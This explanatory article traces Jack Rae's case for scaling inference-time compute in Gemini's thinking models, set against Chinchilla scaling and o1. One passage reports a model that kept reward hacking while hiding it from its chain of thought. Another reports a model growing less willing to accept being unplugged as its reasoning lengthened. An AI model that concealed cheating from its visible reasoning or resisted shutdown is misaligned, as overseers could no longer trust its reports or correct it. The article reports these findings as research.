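# Jack Rae's views on inference-time compute as a new way to scale AI

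## Jack Rae, OpenAI's o1 and the start of Google's thinking models

Jack Rae is a machine-learning researcher who led the work on "thinking" in Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and moved to Meta in mid-2025. A thinking model writes out its reasoning before answering. This increases its inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses on one request. From December 2024 on, Rae argued in posts, interviews and talks that increasing inference-time compute is a new way to make models more capable, in addition to training bigger models on more text, which he had worked on for most of his career.

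A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size usually means how many parameters it has. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the ones before it, and each wrong guess nudges the parameters. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A computer can do the scoring if the task is a maths problem with a known answer, or code that has to pass a set of tests.

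### From memory research to Gopher and Chinchilla

Rae joined DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, in 2014 and first worked on episodic memory, he told the podcaster Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"* in April 2025. His PhD was about giving neural networks a memory that could cover a lifetime of experience. According to his conference biography, AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*, one result was a way for a network to read and write only small parts of a large external memory at a time, which made such memories more practical.

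Rae then worked on language models. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described six of them, the largest being Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. They trained all six on 300 billion tokens and tested them on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks for which those models had published scores. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and spotting toxic language, and much less with maths and logic. Rae and colleagues suggested that this might be due to next-token prediction itself, since facts about the world are easier to learn that way than mathematics, but they left open the possibility that reasoning would appear in still larger models. Three years later, OpenAI's o1 made its most visible gain in maths.

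Gopher turned out to be too big for its training run. The compute that a training run uses is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Rae was one of the authors. They estimated the split in three ways, one of which fitted a formula to the models' final loss, a measure of how badly they predict text:

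L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. Minimising the sum for each compute budget C gives a best model size that grows as C^0.46 and a best amount of text that grows as C^0.54. The other two methods gave exponents even closer to equal. So a model with twice the parameters should be trained on about twice as much text. Until then, most developers had followed advice to use ten times the compute by making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text.

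Chinchilla was the test of this. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, more than seven points above Gopher. It was also cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts Gopher at about one training token per parameter and Chinchilla at 20. Some developers now go far past 20 to get a small model that costs little to run.

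All of this work treats the compute a model uses to answer as something to keep low. Rae later argued that it's often worth increasing.

In between, Rae worked on GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him as "Research benchmark execution lead" and among the people who checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Back at Google, he co-led Gemini's pretraining and then led Gemini Thinking. On 11 June 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Taps Top Researchers From Google, Sesame for New AI Lab* reported that he would probably join Meta's new "superintelligence" team, and The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google* lists him among the recruits. He made his case for thinking in interviews before the move, when he was a Google employee talking about a Google product.

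### o1 and its two charts

OpenAI's o1 brought thinking to wide notice. The company announced the model on 12 September 2024, having trained it with RL to work through a problem in a "chain of thought" before answering. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contains two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the US. The first plots accuracy against the compute used for RL training, and the second against the compute o1 used on the exam itself. Accuracy rises steadily with compute in both.

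People often conflate these two quantities in later debate. OpenAI uses the RL compute once, before release, to change the model's parameters, which improves every later answer. The model uses the compute in the second chart again for each new question, without changing its parameters. A company could reach the limit of one and still be able to increase the other. Both charts also use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute, so equal gains require larger and larger increases in compute.

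The two are hard to separate in the scores on the 2024 AIME exams. GPT-4o was OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, and o1-preview was the early version of o1 that the company released that day.

| Model | One answer per problem | Majority vote of 64 answers | 1,000 answers, ranked by a learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not given |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not given |
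| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

(The main text of the announcement puts GPT-4o at 12%, while the appendix has the figures above.)

In the first column, o1 scores 65 points higher than GPT-4o. That gain can't be credited to RL training alone or to extra compute per problem alone, because o1 had been through RL training that GPT-4o had not and also did a lot more work on each problem before answering. In the bottom row, the model stays the same while the compute per problem grows. Going from one answer to 64 added about nine points, and going from 64 to 1,000 added about ten more, although the method of choosing an answer also changed. The second chart instead tracks the accuracy of single answers as o1 thinks for longer.

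In the top row, GPT-4o gained only four points from sixty-four attempts. Extra compute when answering seems to have helped models more if they had learned to use it through RL. That's one reason people confuse RL with inference-time compute, and why it matters to know which one a claim is about. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, but didn't say what they were.

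### Google's thinking group

Google released its first thinking model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024, fourteen weeks after o1. It was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that showed users its reasoning. In *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes trying it the same day on a harder variant of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a lettuce across a river, and getting a 2,277-token response. He listed three developers that already had models of this kind: OpenAI and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek.

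The press took the model as a reply to OpenAI. The Decoder headlined its article *Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1*. The model led several categories on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, but the ranking did not include the full o1. In his launch post, Rae called the model "a small step".

Rae gave the fullest account of what had happened inside Google to The Cognitive Revolution in April 2025. He said the Gemini team had increasingly used RL to improve reasoning for "at least a year". They used tasks whose answers could be checked, and had released models trained this way before there was a thinking mode. In September or October 2024, Google formed groups specifically to work on thinking and inference-time compute. Within about a month they had what Rae called "modeling breakthroughs", and the December release followed. According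 to an earlier interview reported in Analytics India Magazine's *Google DeepMind's Thinking Models*, the work started in October, and an updated model followed in January 2025 after developers sent in feedback over the holidays.

If this is right, Google already had the RL part of o1's method before o1 appeared. The new element that autumn was a team dedicated to getting long, useful thinking out of it. The Decoder gave much of the credit to Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), who had recently returned to Google through its deal with the start-up Character.ai. Rae described a group effort that more and more people joined as results came in.

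### Why the laboratories arrived together

Labenz asked Rae why nearly every leading developer had produced the same sort of model within a few months, and whether they had invented it independently or swapped secrets at San Francisco parties. Rae thought this could have happened without shared secrets. Researchers are always looking for the next place where progress is possible, and they quickly notice even small signs that someone's model is improving in a particular way. With so many people and so much compute in the field, a promising direction attracts a lot of work very fast. Google also had a low barrier to entry because it was already comfortable applying RL to language models. Rae said he couldn't really comment on other companies, though he imagined that similar things were happening there.

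This doesn't show whether Google was following OpenAI. o1 came out on 12 September and the thinking groups formed in September or October. One would expect that timing if o1 had prompted them, but also if they had grown out of a year of RL work and the "initial signs" of success that Rae mentioned but did not date. His explanation is compatible with both, since it includes noticing other people's progress. A dated record of Google's first experiments with long thinking would help, but Rae didn't offer one.

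Labenz also asked why nobody had got RL to teach a model to reason sooner, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown in early 2025, with a model called R1-Zero, that quite a simple setup could do it. Rae answered that it had been working for a while. The capability had improved without any single decisive discovery until it crossed a threshold where outsiders noticed it. He said that progress on Google's internal measurements can look "almost like a Moore's Law style improvement", a reference to the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Any one change to the training recipe may help or not, but the accumulated changes follow a trend. Users see only the occasional release, so the progress looks to them like a leap. Rae said he had seen the same pattern in pretraining.

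Outsiders can't check Google's internal curves, though OpenAI's two charts show similar steadiness for o1. The people who built these models also remember being surprised. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that o1 took years of research, much of which came to nothing. Lightman, who had long worked on getting models to do maths, described a turning point when a model trained by the new method outscored every specialised system the team had built. It also stopped partway through problems to flag its own mistakes, which Lightman had doubted a language model would ever do. In *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, a conference talk from June 2025, Rae said that the Google team "weren't really sure this would work" and that the first signs of self-correction amazed them.

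The scores could still have been rising smoothly when a new kind of behaviour appeared in the text. But another of Rae's remarks to The Cognitive Revolution fits a smooth trend less well. Labenz had asked why some teams failed to get RL working on smaller models, and Rae said that when five things are broken, you can fix one and see no change at all. People lose heart and conclude that the idea is wrong, he said, but once enough of the problems are fixed, "the whole thing starts to shine". A team in that position would not see steady improvement at first. The regular trend Rae describes probably applies to laboratories that had already got past this stage, as Google had by 2024.

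### Rae's main statements

- **December 2024:** the launch post for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.
- **24 February 2025:** Google AI: Release Notes' *Developing Google DeepMind's Thinking Models* (2025), an interview on Google's own podcast with Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager there. Rae calls thinking "truly a new paradigm".
- **17 March 2025:** Unsupervised Learning's *Google Researchers Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae on Scaling Test-time Compute*, a joint interview with Shazeer on a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint.
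- **5 April 2025:** the interview with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, soon after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **June 2025:** Rae's talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers.

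## How a model spends more compute on a question

In his June 2025 talk, Rae described the history of language models as a series of bottlenecks that researchers had to identify before they could remove. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a small language model from hand-counted statistics about which word follows which. Improving it would have taken far more text and computing power than he had. By the 2000s Google had both, and it trained word-count models on trillions of tokens for speech recognition and translation. Those models could use only the previous few words, because the storage they needed grew exponentially with the length of the sequences they counted. In the 2010s, recurrent neural networks removed that limit by compressing everything read so far into one internal state, but the state had a fixed size, so it lost details. Attention, the central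 operation in the transformer, keeps a representation of every earlier token and draws on the relevant ones.

Rae says the bottleneck in 2024 was that models had to answer immediately. A request passes through the layers of the network to produce the first word of the answer, and a hard question goes through the same number of layers as an easy one. Rae called this "a constant amount of compute", which simplifies a little, because longer requests take more compute to read and a model that writes out its working as part of the answer gets extra passes through the network. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that asking for intermediate steps improves answers in arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. So earlier models could already use more compute on a question, but they'd had little training in using it well.

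### Why not just use a larger model?

A larger model does more work before it answers, which partly relieves the bottleneck. Rae objected that people might want a thousand or a million times more thinking for a hard or valuable problem, and much less for a simple one.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and an answer of 200 tokens:

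| Illustrative model | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, answers at once | 200 | 4 × 10^13 |
| 100 billion parameters, 20,000 thinking tokens first | 20,200 | about 4 × 10^15 |
| 10 trillion parameters, answers at once | 200 | 4 × 10^15 |

Thinking multiplies the compute by about 100. To use that much compute while answering immediately, a model would need about 10 trillion parameters. For a millionfold increase, it would need 10^17. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model 100 times larger also needs 100 times as much text, so training it would take 10,000 times the compute. The owner would then pay the higher running cost on every request, including trivial ones.

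The table compares amounts of work, and equal work doesn't guarantee equally good answers. Rae said users might want the thousandfold and millionfold range, but he didn't report results at that scale.

The sum leaves out the compute used by attention, which grows as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. With a width of about 8,000, attention adds roughly 30% at 20,000 tokens, equals everything else at about 64,000, and takes about 15 times as much at a million. The sum is therefore a decent estimate for the thinking lengths of 2025 but far too low for the "millions" of tokens that Rae hopes models will eventually use, unless developers find a form of attention that needs less compute.

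Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini as a network that activates only some of its parameters for each token, so the estimate of two operations per parameter applies only to the active ones.

### The loop and how RL trains it

A thinking model works like this:

1. The request becomes tokens, which the model reads.
2. The model writes one thinking token. That token joins the text, and the network runs again to produce the next one, with everything written so far available to it.
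3. At some point the model ends the thinking stage. In open models such as DeepSeek's R1, it does so by writing a special marker.
4. The model writes its answer, drawing on both the request and the thinking.

The gain comes from step 2. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, every later forward pass (one run through the network) can use it, so the model can build long chains of dependent steps that wouldn't fit into one pass. Google said this stage can take up to "tens of thousands of forward passes". The model learns when to stop, so it can learn to stop early on an easy question.

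RL makes the extra tokens useful. Suppose Gemini tries a maths problem sixteen times and earns a reward for the five correct attempts. Training makes the thinking in those five attempts more likely and the thinking in the other eleven less likely. The reward doesn't identify which steps helped, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Useful habits emerge only because, over many problems, they appear more often in successful attempts. Rae called the signal "very vague" and thought it remarkable that the method works.

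Rae showed the audience an early example, a problem about predicting integers. In its thinking tokens, the model proposed a formula, tested it, wrote that it didn't hold and tried another approach. This self-correction had greatly surprised the team. He said that models have since learned to break problems into parts, explore several solutions, draft pieces of code and use tools. One chosen example doesn't show how often models did any of this, or how often it led to a right answer.

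RL could build on examples of these habits in the pretraining data. Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that this data includes plenty of essays and online discussions in which people explain their reasoning. That's why telling an older model to think step by step had some effect. Asking people to record their reasoning on purpose was much less useful. Rae suspects that people aren't very good at describing their inner monologue.

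Rae prefers the simplest recipe that produces a strong model, with as few assumptions as possible about how the model should reason, and he compared this to Occam's razor. In practice, though, the team also tried human data and text generated by other models, and kept whatever worked best. Google also reports using models as judges for some rewards, alongside answers that a computer can check. The first Flash Thinking model often used a fixed template to break down a problem. Rae saw this as a fault, since a model that always uses the same template probably isn't getting the most from its thinking.

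### Thinking budgets

Before thinking models, developers who wanted a better or cheaper answer had to pick a different model size. Rae described the thinking budget as "a more granular slider" between cost and quality. In Google's documentation, the budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 128 to 32,768 tokens. For 2.5 Flash it runs from zero, which turns thinking off, to 24,576. By default both models adjust the amount of thinking to the request. A model may exceed its budget, and customers pay for every thinking token.

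Google soon replaced the slider as the main control with named levels such as "low" and "high", introduced with Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes these levels as "relative guidelines" with no strict guarantee about tokens. They give developers less precision, but they also bring thinking closer to working without much tuning, which Rae also wanted.

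Higher settings usually help. Google found that accuracy rose with the budget on competition maths, coding and graduate-level science questions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks mix several kinds of thinking, found the same in newer models. Going from low to high effort raised the scores of the models that gained most, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the benchmark's ability scale, which is about the gap between two different frontier models. The step from low to medium helped most on spatial tasks (0.42 points) and least on tasks about keeping to constraints (0.17).

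The gains can also stop. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on tax returns stopped improving above a certain token budget.

### When more thinking makes answers worse

Rae conceded in the talk that "we can find examples of our models overthinking on tasks". He treated this mainly as waste, to be fixed by making models faster and cheaper. Such waste can arise because a reward for correct answers alone doesn't discourage long thinking. Meta later added a penalty for it.

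Overthinking can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, published a month after the talk, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on tasks designed to make long thinking fail. In the "controlled" version of the test, they asked for a particular amount of thinking. In the "natural" version, they let the model decide how long to think, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

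In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With the probabilities, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its thinking grew longer. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version when the question contained five distractions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, but it dropped when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox. Adding distractions then improved its score, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

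In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible factors but weaker predictors. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed this.

The result on logic puzzles is the hardest to reconcile with Rae's account. These "zebra puzzles" give clues about who has which job or lives in which house, and the solver fills in the grid. In the natural version, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. In short solutions the models worked through the clues in order, while in long ones they often tested one hypothesis after another and second-guessed sound deductions. The habit of posing and rejecting hypotheses had impressed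 the Google team, so it can help or hurt depending on whether the model stops at the right point.

Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being unplugged. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of acceptance fell from 60% to 47% with more thinking, while o3's rose slightly and R1's barely changed. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy, so the drop seems specific to Claude Sonnet 4.

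These results challenge Rae's view, but they have limits. The researchers built or chose the tasks to expose failures, and they found that accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests however long the models thought. In the natural version, a model may write more because it's already going wrong, so the length may be a result of the error rather than its cause. The controlled version is less open to this objection, and its results are more mixed. R1's collapse on the fruit question disappeared, and o3 improved with longer thinking when the distraction was Python code. But Claude Opus 4 got worse in both versions, so at least some of the harm from longer thinking seems to be real.

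None of the nine models was a Gemini, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a related finding about Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and with a larger thinking budget, the model attempted more factual questions and gave more false answers. In one case, it declined to answer when a 256-token budget cut off its thinking, but gave a confident wrong answer when the budget was larger.

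Work from 2026 mostly supports the idea that distraction is the main danger. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of short and long answers on four benchmarks. Without distractions, longer thinking was associated with better results on two benchmarks and worse results on the other two. With misleading material added, it was associated with worse results on all four, for every model. This comparison also used the natural method, with the same weakness. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy that rises with length and then falls, and cites cases where a model had the right answer and abandoned it while re-checking. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that errors across repeated attempts at the same task became less consistent the longer models reasoned and acted.

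*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra compute improves answers when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge between them. Length alone doesn't help. This would explain why maths and code gain so much, since a model can often check its own work there. It can't check its answer in the same way when the question is whether sleep matters more than study.

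### Readable thoughts and hidden ones

Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that thinking tokens are "supposed to be a scratch space", where the model works out how to give the best answer. One philosophy is to leave them alone if the answers improve, even when the tokens look repetitive or useless. Gemini's thinking tokens were mostly in English even when the question was in another language, and the team debated whether this made for a bad product or helped the model reason.

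Labenz asked about the risks of training the thoughts themselves. OpenAI had found that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating on its tasks, the model later resumed cheating without mentioning it in its thoughts. Rae said that thoughts shown to users should be "interpretable and faithful to the computation that the model is taking", and that developers probably shouldn't add training goals that encourage deceit. Labenz had suggested ruling out all training on the thoughts, but Rae didn't go that far. It is also hard to make thoughts both useful and faithful, because RL rewards them for leading to good answers, not for accurately recording the model's computation. Google showed users the raw thoughts at the time, but by September 2026 its API returned only summaries.

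A model could also reason without readable thoughts. Labenz described a paper from Meta in which the model feeds its internal vector, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of writing a token at the end of each pass. This is called reasoning in latent space. The model reached similar performance in fewer passes, and there was some evidence that it could explore several options at once. Labenz found the method scary because nobody can read the vectors.

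Rae opposed banning a technique before anyone had studied it, unless the arguments for a ban were extremely strong. He pointed to MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that planned ahead using internal vectors instead of the actual board positions its predecessor AlphaZero used. MuZero was more powerful than AlphaZero, and researchers could still decode its vectors into positions.

Labenz objected that a game has a definite state to decode into, such as a board position, but we know of nothing comparable for the thoughts of a general-purpose AI. Even Anthropic's recent work on tracing a model's reasoning, which Labenz admired, accounted for only about half of the behaviour it studied.

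Rae replied that more capable models will also be better tools for studying models, so he expected interpretability to keep pace with capability. He gave no measurements to support this forecast. He added that researchers need a way to check thoughts against the underlying computation, whether those thoughts are text or vectors. OpenAI's experiment had already shown the need for this, because it found that readable thoughts can leave out what matters. But readers can at least compare text with the model's behaviour, whereas they would first need tools to decode vectors.

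## Whether reasoning adds to pretraining or replaces it

Thinking models arrived just as people in the industry began to doubt that bigger pretraining runs would keep producing worthwhile gains. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations. Both stories relied on anonymous sources and included no measurements that would show outsiders whether progress was slowing generally or particular runs had disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that "there is no wall".

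Smaller gains wouldn't by themselves have contradicted any known scaling law. The Chinchilla formula from 2022 already predicts them. Its exponent for model size is about 0.34, so multiplying the parameters by ten removes a little over half of the loss that comes from the model being too small. The next tenfold increase removes the same share of what is left, so the gain is smaller.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, made a different argument at the NeurIPS conference that December. He said that pretraining as people knew it would end because computing power keeps growing and the supply of text doesn't. "We have but one internet," he said, comparing data to a fossil fuel. He named agents, artificially generated data and inference-time compute as possible successors. In the Chinchilla formula, if the number of training tokens D stops growing, adding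 parameters can't push the loss below E + B/D^β, so a company could reach that limit even if every scaling law held perfectly.

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said the field had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now back to research, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He also said, going by posts on Twitter, that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, and that companies now used more compute for RL than for pretraining. So a year after predicting the end of pretraining, he didn't think it had stopped improving.

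### What Rae claimed

In his June 2025 talk, Rae said that thinking "stacks" on the older ways of improving a model. Developers can scale data and model size in pretraining, then the quality and diversity of human feedback in post-training. Thinking lets them scale inference-time compute as well. Rae said Google was investing in all of these and getting "kind of a multiplicative effect".

He didn't call pretraining exhausted in that talk or in his April interview with The Cognitive Revolution. In April he said people had come to see pretraining as "completely solved, completely obvious". He recalled that about six years earlier, training a model with 100 billion parameters was closer to alchemy, and many things could go wrong. He credited Gemini 2.5 Pro to the pretraining and post-training teams as well as his own. He also said that Google had taught its models to read very long inputs a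 year before, and that this turned out to combine well with thinking, because some problems need both a million tokens of material and a long time to reason about it.

Nothing in either appearance supports the idea that Rae saw thinking as a replacement for pretraining. However, he still worked at Google at the time and was unlikely to say publicly that one of the company's largest investments had stopped working.

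Unsupervised Learning advertised "Reactions to Ilya & AGI" in its March 2025 episode with Rae and Noam Shazeer. Machine-generated summaries of it tend not to distinguish between the two guests, so they are a poor guide to what Rae thought of Sutskever's argument.

Rae also thought pretraining could use more than text. He told The Cognitive Revolution that developers began with text because it is compressed and rich in knowledge, and that training on video, images and audio together gives a model a better picture of the world. For a specialised source such as genomic data, he would ask how much the model's general knowledge helps with the new task. If it helps little, the model may as well call a separate specialist system as a tool. His comments suggest that the internet's supply of writing isn't a hard limit on pretraining, though he didn't offer them as an answer to the shortage of text.

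### Why perfect prediction wouldn't be enough

Rae's reason for wanting more than pretraining starts from the best case for it. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in −log₂(p) bits. A token it considered 50% likely costs one bit, and a token it gave one chance in 1,024 costs ten. Better prediction therefore means better compression. If P is the true distribution of text and Q is the model's, the average cost per token is:

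H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, which corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula. KL(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match.

Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that a model at this floor would best understand the world that produced the text. He cited Claude Shannon and Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Rae said this was the only part of the subject where he had a strong theoretical conviction.

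Even so, he said, "that object is not what we really want for AGI". If 30% of students solved a hard exam problem, a model that perfectly predicted their answers would solve it 30% of the time and make the students' usual mistakes the rest of the time. Rae said that pretraining captures both good and bad reasoning, and that post-training then drops many kinds of behaviour to concentrate on a few useful ones. He also wants models to follow instructions, do complex tasks that nobody has done before and cope with unfamiliar environments.

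An obvious reply is that the perfect predictor must also be able to predict how the best students write, so putting "full marks" at the top of the exam script should make it produce a correct answer much more often. On this view, the model already has the ability and the developer only has to find a way to elicit it. Rae partly agrees, since he credits pretraining data for the success of step-by-step prompts. The reply is weaker for tasks that nobody has done, because KL(P‖Q) weights mistakes by how often each context occurs in real text. A model can therefore score very well and still be hopeless in situations that people have never written about.

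### Do the gains multiply?

Testing for a multiplicative effect would take at least four scores, from a weaker and a stronger base model, each with and without thinking. Thinking should raise both models' scores by the same amount if the gains add, and raise the stronger model's score more if they multiply. The result also depends on the scale used to measure gains, because a score of 60% can't double when the maximum is 100%. Rae didn't present a comparison like this.

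Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, argued in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that applying the reasoning recipe to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have gained almost nothing. We would expect this if reasoning multiplies the abilities a model gets from pretraining, because GPT-2 was very weak. But this is an expert's guess about an experiment, and it doesn't show whether thinking keeps getting more valuable as good models get better.

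Rae's own evidence was a chart of recent Gemini releases that plotted performance in maths, code and science against inference-time compute on a log scale. Performance rose with compute, from Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which had no thinking mode, to the first release of 2.5 Pro. Rae concluded that "test-time scaling is working empirically."

The chart alone can't show that. The model at the left end is from Google's smaller, cheaper Flash line, and the one at the right end is from the Pro line. According to Rae's account of 2.5 Pro, Google also improved its pretraining and post-training between the two models. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. Varying the thinking budget within one model is a much fairer test, and Google found that accuracy rose with the budget.

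Another comparison in the talk comes closer to isolating the effect of inference-time compute. On problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, 2.5 Pro performed at about the 50th percentile of human participants. Deep Think, a mode built on the same model that uses longer chains of thought and runs several in parallel, reached the 65th. Most of that gain probably comes from inference-time compute and the method for using it. Rae expected the gains from improving the base model and Deep Think to add up as well, but one pair of scores can't confirm that.

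In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that evaluators should publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. Curves for several base models would show whether better pretraining only raises the whole curve or also makes it steeper.

### When thinking beats a bigger model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), published a month before o1, is the best-known early attempt to trade pretraining compute against inference compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference compute on competition maths problems. In one method, the model wrote many solutions, and a scorer trained to rate individual steps guided the search among them. In another, the model revised its answer several times in a row.

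Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them. The model did best on easier problems by revising its answers, while harder ones needed more independent attempts or search. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of writing many answers and picking the best, while using about a quarter of the compute.

They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, holding total compute equal. If the larger model has M times the parameters, then at six operations per parameter per token for training and two for answering, the smaller one can multiply its inference-time compute by:

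M + 3(M − 1) × (pretraining tokens ÷ tokens written in use)

The exchange rate depends heavily on how much people will use the model. With M = 14, it works out like this:

| Tokens written in use, compared with pretraining tokens | Inference-time compute the smaller model can spend |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 404 times as much |
| The same number | 53 times as much |
| Ten times as many | About 18 times as much |

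The smaller model with extra inference-time compute often did better than the larger model on easy and medium problems, and could do better on harder ones if the expected use was light. On the hardest problems, extra inference-time compute barely helped, and the larger model was the better use of compute. The larger model was also the better choice under heavy use, because the compute saved by training a smaller model was then spread over more questions.

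These results predate RL-trained reasoning models, so the exact boundary is out of date. They still fit Rae's view better than the idea that thinking replaces pretraining. Extra attempts help a model that occasionally gets a problem right, but something else has to bring the model to that point.

### Does RL teach new skills?

RL might teach a model new concepts. Labenz suggested to Rae that pretraining gives a model its concepts and post-training determines how the model uses them. He asked whether models learned anything fundamentally new in post-training, and whether that would change as post-training's share of compute rose from around 1% to 10%.

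Rae's sense was that RL has to do more than reshape what models absorbed by imitating human text if they are going to surpass people at critical tasks. He hoped that RL would teach them to combine primitive skills into more advanced ones. This argument is about what AGI would require and doesn't show that RL was already doing this. Rae called the matter a research direction and a bet.

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. An ability that is almost invisible in a single answer can therefore show up clearly. An invented example with two problems shows why RL can raise one score and lower the other:

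| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | About 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after RL on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the reasoning that the RL-trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made good solutions easier to reach but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training on a stronger model's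 solutions, however, widened that range.

With this many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning. They also saw the same pattern in coding, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests. A more practical objection is that someone who asks one question wants one good answer, so raising the success rate from 1% to 90% is very valuable to them, even if the skill was arguably there all along.

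Nvidia researchers replied a month later. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped RL too soon and relied too much on maths, which the models had already been trained on heavily. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. To keep the long run stable, they penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

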